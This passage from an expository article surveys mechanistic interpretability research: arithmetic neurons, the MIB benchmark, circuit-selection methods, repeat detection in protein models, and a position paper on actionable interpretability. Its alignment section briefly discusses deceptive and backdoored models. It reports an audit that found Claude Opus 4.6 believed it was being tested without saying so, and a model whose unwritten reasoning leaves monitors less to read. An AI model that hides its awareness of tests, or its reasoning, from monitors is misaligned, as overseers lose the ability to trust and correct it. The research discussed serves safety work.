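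Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, support the importance of these neurons. They compared bare sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models and found a set of important neurons shared across the formats. Where a model solved a problem in code or words but failed on the bare sum, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. However, only 31% of the shared neurons were classified into exactly the same families of heuristics in all three formats. The study reuses the 2024 paper's classification method, so it does not independently test whether "heuristic" is the right description. *The Shape of Addition*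 (2026) describes the mechanisms as still debated and proposes another account, in which a model tracks carrying as a continuous quantity and then rounds it.

### A benchmark for interpretability methods

Each of these studies chose its own tasks and measures, so it is hard to tell whether one method for finding circuits is better than another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICML conference, introduced a common test called the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Reusch is sixteenth of 23 authors. The paper's contribution statement lists Reusch under writing and, like everyone else, under editing, but not under coding, baseline evaluations or creating the data sets.

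The benchmark's first track tests methods for locating circuits, defined here as sets of edges, or connections between components. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness f of each one. The components outside the circuit take the values they would have on a slightly altered prompt, and performance is the gap between the logits of the right answer and the altered prompt's answer.

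Researchers had used faithfulness for two different purposes, so Mueller and colleagues split it into two scores. If C_k is a circuit with a proportion k of the model's edges, the scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is higher, and so better, for methods that find the components which help the model answer correctly. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, including the effects of harmful components, so 0 is best. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit without the harmful components may favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

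The best method overall was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), in the version that varies the model's inputs. Exact patching requires a separate run for each edge. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each component's output by the gradient, which indicates how sensitive the answer is to that output. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging over several steps between the two prompts. On the Mary and John task with the Qwen-2.5 model, random circuits had a CMD of 0.72, plain attribution 0.15 and EAP-IG 0.02. Exact patching of single edges did surprisingly badly, at 0.49. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it doesn't account for how edges work in combination.

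The second track concerns causal variables, the intermediate quantities that a model might compute on the way to an answer, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25 = 42. A method identifies a part of the model's vectors that may hold this quantity. The evaluators then run the model on 17 + 25 but replace that part with its value from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the part does hold the carry, the model should answer 32. Faithfulness in this track is the share of such tests that give the predicted result.

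Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the relevant directions in a vector from labelled examples, usually did best. Sparse autoencoders, a popular way to split vectors into many separate features without labels, did no better than the vector's plain dimensions. For the continent of a city in Llama-3.1, DAS averaged 75% across layers, compared with 68% for selected plain dimensions and 64% for selected autoencoder features. DAS's lead is unsurprising, since it is the only method of the three that uses labels to build its features. The autoencoder result is more informative, because the autoencoder features and plain dimensions were selected in the same way.

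No method located the carried 1 convincingly. The best layer in Llama-3.1 reached 65%, and the results for Gemma-2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable or may store it in a more complicated form. This is some evidence against column addition, but it does not help to choose between heuristic neurons and the helix, since neither requires an explicit carry.

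### Choosing better edges

The BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for an open competition in 2025. The Technion entry, described by Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how edges are selected from them. Nikankin, Dana Arad and Itay Itzhak share first authorship, and Reusch is fourth of seven. The standard method is greedy. It starts at the model's output and works backwards, adding the best-scoring edges at each step. The group tried three changes:

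- Bootstrapping recomputes the scores on ten random resamples of the training data and drops edges whose scores are not reliably positive or negative. In GPT-2, 9.1% of edges changed sign between samples on the Mary and John task.
- A ratio rule reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores. The remaining places go to the edges with the largest scores of either sign.
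- Integer linear programming (ILP) chooses all the edges together. It maximises Σ a(e)·x(e), where a(e) is the score of edge e and x(e) is 1 if the circuit includes it and 0 otherwise, subject to a limit on the number of edges and a requirement that no component is left unconnected.

The group combined ILP with the ratio rule for CMD and with bootstrapping for CPR. The table gives the results on the public test sets. IOI is the Mary and John task, MCQA has simple multiple-choice questions, and ARC has easy school science questions.

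| Task and model | CMD, greedy | CMD, new | CPR, greedy | CPR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.490 | 2.506 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.266 | 2.509 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.616 | 5.452 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.061 | 1.093 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.877 | 1.915 |
| ARC, Gemma-2 | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.910 | 1.892 |

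The new methods did better in four of six cases on each score, mostly by small margins. The largest gain was 11%, in CPR for Qwen-2.5 on IOI. Bootstrapping probably accounts for most of the improvement in CPR. On the validation data, bootstrapping alone beat the greedy method in all six cases, whereas ILP alone did worse than greedy in four. ILP was much better at maximising the total score of the chosen edges, but this hardly improved faithfulness, which led Nikankin and colleagues to suspect that the edge scores were the problem. ILP also becomes very slow on large models, and the best ratio has to be found separately for each task.

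In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) judged the Technion entry especially strong on CMD and a rival entry, which averaged several scoring methods, strongest on CPR, but named no overall winner. Only three teams entered this track. Arad and Belinkov were organisers of the task and also belonged to the Technion team, although the scores came from an automatic evaluation on hidden data. On that data, the Technion entry did much worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09. In the track on causal variables, one team used non-linear projections to improve on DAS for several variables, but its best result for the carried 1 was still 65%. Arad and colleagues caution that very flexible projections can find features that the model does not contain.

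### Repeated segments in proteins

The fourth paper, *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, ICML 2026), applies circuit discovery to protein language models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence much as BERT learns to predict hidden words. The first author, Gal Pomerants, is listed as Gal Kesten-Pomeranz on the shared-task paper. Reusch is third of six authors, and two of the others, Tomer Tsaban and Ora Schueler-Furman, are at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

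Many proteins contain a segment twice. The copies often drift apart through mutation, which makes such repeats hard to detect. In one example from the paper, where each letter is an amino acid and the gap is the hidden one, the two copies are

LRHQLSFYG_PFALG and LRHQLSFYGVAFALG.

The model should fill the gap with V, although the next letter differs between the copies. The group tested the models ESM-3 and ESM-C on random sequences with an exact repeat, natural proteins with an exact repeat, and natural proteins whose copies differ in up to half of their positions. ESM-3 filled the gap correctly in 99.8% of cases for the random sequences, 99.0% for the natural exact repeats and 79.0% for the inexact repeats, and ESM-C did about as well. As in the arithmetic study, the later analysis covers only the cases where the model answered correctly.

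The group found the circuits using EAP-IG and compared each sequence with a version in which they had replaced every amino acid in the intact copy with its most likely substitute from BLOSUM62, a standard table of how readily amino acids replace one another in evolution. The circuit for approximate repeats in ESM-3 reliably included 149 of the model's 1,152 attention heads. Of these, 99 attend a fixed number of positions forward or back, 43 attend preferentially to particular amino acids and seven are induction heads.

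Induction heads are well known from language models. When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, such a head looks back to the token after the first "A" and raises the probability of "B". In the protein models, the head looks from the gap to the matching position in the other copy. The process runs roughly as follows:

- In the early layers, position heads collect the surroundings of the gap. Neurons that respond to single amino acids, or to groups that BLOSUM62 treats as interchangeable, record what kind of amino acid is at each position.
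- In the middle layers, induction heads use this context to find the matching position and copy its amino acid. Neurons that respond to repeated regions mostly hold the prediction back.
- In the last layers, MLPs adjust the probabilities of the possible amino acids.

The similarity neurons probably help the model align two copies that no longer match exactly. The evidence for the order of events comes from attribution scores and the logit lens. Induction heads were the first group to favour the correct amino acid, and along with the MLPs they had the strongest direct effect on the output. Position heads had little direct effect but influenced the MLPs and the induction heads. Pomerants and colleagues call this a plausible path. That caution seems right, since attribution scores are approximations and the researchers chose the categories for grouping neurons in advance. The mechanism is similar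 in both models, but only ESM-3 has important neurons for amino acids that break up protein helices, possibly because it was also trained on structural data.

The group also tested whether exact and approximate repeats depend on the same mechanism. The circuit for approximate repeats contained most of the components of the two circuits for exact repeats. On exact repeats, its faithfulness relative to those circuits was above 1.0, meaning it did at least as well as they did. The circuits for exact repeats could not fully handle approximate ones. This suggests that the model has one core mechanism, with some extra parts to handle mutations. The advantage of the circuit for approximate repeats may be partly due to its size, since it used about 17% of the model's components and the others used about 14%. The hidden amino acid was always the same in both copies, so the experiments show how the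 model copies across a mutated region, but not how it predicts a mutation.

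## Workshops and a position paper on making interpretability useful

The Technion papers mostly explain how a model does something, and leave open how the explanation should be used. Reusch has also worked on that question, co-organising two workshops on "actionable interpretability", meaning interpretability research whose findings guide decisions outside the field. In 2026 the organisers and five other researchers published a position paper arguing that the field should judge its work by this standard.

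### The workshops in Vancouver and San Francisco

The first workshop took place on 19 July 2025 at the ICML conference in Vancouver. Reusch organised it with Tal Haklay of the Technion, Hadas Orgad, Marius Mosbach, Sarah Wiegreffe, Ian Tenney of Google DeepMind and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University. By 2026 Orgad was at Harvard's Kempner Institute, Mosbach at McGill University and the Mila institute, and Wiegreffe at the University of Maryland.

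The organisers of the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability called for papers on practical uses of interpretability against problems such as hallucination and bias, and on how it compares with other techniques such as prompting and fine-tuning. They also invited papers that questioned whether actionability should be a goal. The workshop accepted more than 80 posters, including one on the MIB benchmark. The ICML programme lists four invited talks, four shorter talks and a panel. Byron Wallace asked what, if anything, interpretability can do for healthcare, Eric Wong spoke about explanations for experts, and Sarah Schwettmann discussed AI systems that investigate other AI systems.

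During the panel, someone asked how to interest other researchers, who often doubt that interpretability is useful. One panellist joked that there was no need to convince anyone, and that people who did not believe in scientific understanding could just add more GPUs. The audience applauded, but every panellist then admitted that it was not that simple.

A participant who works on additive models, which are simple enough for people to read directly, later wrote that this attitude seemed to contradict the purpose of the workshop. The participant mainly criticized the discussions for neglecting the role of subject experts. In one well-known case, an additive model rated asthma patients as having a low risk of dying from pneumonia, and it takes medical knowledge to see that this correlation is misleading. Wong's projects had relied on two experts in astronomy and three in healthcare. If the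 participant is right, better methods and standards will not help much in fields where interpretability researchers have no such collaborators.

The second workshop was part of COLM, a conference on language models, in San Francisco on 9 October 2026. The organisers again wanted work that goes beyond theory, with concrete improvements in alignment, robustness and applications, and also asked why such improvements are hard to achieve. Klinger (2026) writes in *Conference Report* that COLM as a whole accepted 856 of 2,939 submitted papers and sold out after admitting 3,000 people.

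### What counts as actionable

The position paper draws partly on the discussions in Vancouver. All seven organisers co-wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) with five others, four of whom had spoken at the workshop. Reusch's place as sixth of the twelve is little indication of Reusch's share of the work, since the paper lists nine of them alphabetically as equal contributors. The group published a plain-language companion, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability*, in February 2026 and the preprint in May. The paper is in the ICML 2026 programme as *Position: Interpretability Can Be Actionable*.

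Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people make because of the insight and would not have made otherwise. This last condition is hard to verify afterwards, because a developer who fixes a fault after reading an analysis of the model might have found the same fix by trial and error.

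Actionability is a matter of degree, and the paper measures it on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action, from a vague remark that the work "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how well they show the action helps. A 2021 study by Geva and others, which described MLPs as a kind of memory that stores keys and values, was low on both. It suggested no specific action, but it led others to develop methods for editing the facts a model has stored. Orgad and colleagues place those methods high on both dimensions.

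The position paper does not classify Reusch and Belinkov's study of generative retrieval, but the study would probably rate fairly high on concreteness and low on validation. Reusch and Belinkov proposed training only the necessary components and simplifying the decoder to speed up search. They named the layers involved, so another researcher would know where to start, but they did not measure the savings from either change. Their reduced decoder gives the search proposal some support because it shows how much accuracy the model would lose, but it does not test the training proposal. Stronger validation would require training only the chosen components and comparing the cost and accuracy with those of ordinary fine-tuning.

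By the same measure, Reusch's last Dresden study was better validated, although it described the model's internals in less detail. It showed that removing the shortcut from the training data improved the model's accuracy.

### Why so little research reaches practice

Orgad and colleagues name three kinds of barrier, the first of which is incentives. Journals and conferences accept interpretability papers that offer only a new method, while reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve on a known benchmark, but interpretability has few agreed tests of success.

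The second is the research itself. Many studies use small models and artificial tasks, such as predicting a single token, and do not compare their methods with alternatives. Others never explain what anyone could do with the findings. For 21.8% of the submissions to the 2025 workshop, at least one reviewer, though not necessarily a majority, flagged the work as insufficiently actionable. The share would probably be higher for the field as a whole, because these researchers had chosen to submit to a workshop on this subject.

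The third barrier is deployment, because using these methods takes specialised knowledge and most of them require access to a model's weights and activations. Concern about the safety of the most powerful models motivates much of the research, but companies usually keep those models' weights private. This is mainly a problem for outsiders, since a company's own staff can examine its models.

Another position paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, supports part of this diagnosis. From an analysis of recent conference papers and a survey of practitioners, it concludes that explanations rarely influence real workflows. It puts more of the blame on unclear problem definitions and the lack of systems for feeding explanations back into practice.

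Orgad and colleagues propose comparing interpretability methods with whatever a practitioner would otherwise use, instead of only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". If a method for steering a model makes it refuse harmful requests more reliably, they would check whether a well-written prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning would have done so too. They would judge explanations meant for people by whether users make better decisions, and methods meant for regulators by whether they make safety audits feasible or cost less than blunt measures such as pausing deployment.

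The paper ends with a checklist for researchers, which in shortened form is:

1. Start from a specific problem that the research should eventually help to solve.
2. Decide who could act on the findings, such as developers, doctors or policymakers, and write for them.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Where possible, carry out the action and show its effects.
5. Test it on large models and realistic data.
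6. Check that it beats standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, works in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and gives explanations that the audience can use.

The retrieval study falls short mainly on the fourth and sixth points. The MIB benchmark helps with comparisons within the field, but it would not satisfy the sixth point either, because it ranks interpretability methods against each other.

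### Whether alignment requires interpretability

Orgad and colleagues write that alignment, the task of making AI systems behave as people intend, "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because it depends on the goals that a model has learned to optimise. They argue for this briefly, asking whether anyone could credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. They also ask whether black-box tests, which look only at inputs and outputs, could rule out backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

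These are good reasons to think that testing behaviour is not enough. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a deceptive model might behave well whenever it detects a test. But the conclusion also requires that only interpretability could supply the missing evidence, and the paper does not argue for this. Detailed knowledge of how developers trained a model might supply some of it. Someone who defines alignment by what a model does, not by what it optimises for, could also reject the starting point.

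Even if the claim is true, interpretability might not be able to establish alignment either. Orgad and colleagues themselves say that verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms is a largely unsolved problem, even when the weights are public. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish. The paper points out that probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have not learned anything. An explanation that makes a model look aligned would therefore need careful testing against other explanations.

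Better evidence supports the more modest claim that interpretability can reveal things black-box tests miss. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an internal vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. They used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this. AI agents with the tool also did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

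The need for such tools may be growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for human or automated monitors to read. Both sources come from Anthropic, whose staff can inspect Claude's internals, so they also illustrate developers' advantage over outside researchers.

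The claims about alignment are the joint view of twelve people, and there is little basis for attributing them to Reusch individually. The Azrieli Foundation's profile of Reusch is about search and does not mention AI risk or governance.

### Objections and replies

David Bau, a co-author of the MIB benchmark, defended curiosity-driven research in an essay in December 2025. According to Orgad and colleagues, he argues that no one yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. They agree, and want the field to track actionability without requiring it of every study. Their example of Geva's work on MLPs supports Bau, since other people put that work to practical use later.

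The reply may not remove the conflict in practice. If reviewers treat actionability as a core criterion, as the paper recommends, they will tend to prefer a study with a tested application to an equally good exploratory one. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh has a similar worry about practically minded interpretability in general. Researchers who study a model's internals have to beat black-box methods that don't require this extra work. Yogesh fears that a better score will become the only recognised form of progress, and that research which mainly improves understanding will disappear. The disagreement is now prominent enough that Lee and Arcuschin Moreno made the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches a theme of their own 2026 ICML workshop, the *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

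Other critics accept that interpretability needs a practical goal but think only safety should count. Some also worry that interpretability findings could make models more capable and so more dangerous. Orgad and colleagues cite the Google DeepMind team among those who put safety first. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole models in favour of problems that matter directly for advanced AI going well.

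Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that covers both safety and performance, but this does not resolve the worry about dangerous capabilities. The choice of standard affects how one judges Reusch's research, because faster search would count as a success under the broader standard but hardly at all under the narrower one.

The most practical doubt about interpretability is whether it beats simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues concede that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence that it does. They cite AxBench, a benchmark where prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. They reply that the field is young, that fair comparisons will reduce the doubt, and that some work is already useful. In one of their stronger examples, robot learning researchers traced which demonstrations harmed a robot's performance and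 got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

Another, weaker example is a system that matched GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost by sending each question to a suitable model. They acknowledge in their appendix that it used a separate scoring function and not interpretability techniques directly. Whether interpretability helps probably depends on the task. Simpler methods often work better for steering, while the later results from Anthropic suggest that access to a model's internals can help with auditing.

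In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman agrees with the paper's practical aim but finds its guidance too loose. The checklist calls for a clear goal and a concrete intervention but doesn't define a concrete task. Hullman would define it by the possible states of the world s, the available actions a, the information x that the decision-maker sees, and a rule u(a, s) that scores each action. In Hullman's example, an auditor sees a model's outputs and an explanation, then decides whether the training data included toxic comments. The auditor scores 1 for being correct and 0 for being wrong.

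The framework also shows how much any explanation could help. An ideal decision-maker, who knows how often each state and signal occur together, would gain the following from seeing x:

V = E[maxₐ E(u(a, s) | x)] − maxₐ E(u(a, s)).

The first term is the best average score with the information, and the second is the best score from knowing only how common each state is. Suppose half of the models had toxic training data, so guessing scores 50%, and an ideal auditor with the information would score 55%. The information could then add at most five percentage points, so a study that finds no benefit from an explanation may only show that the task was a poor test.

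Hullman adds that this limit applies to any type of explanation, because an explanation only repackages information that is already available. That holds if the ideal auditor already has everything used to compute the explanation. It seems less certain when the explanation draws on internal activations and the auditor would otherwise see only the model's text, which is where interpretability should help most.
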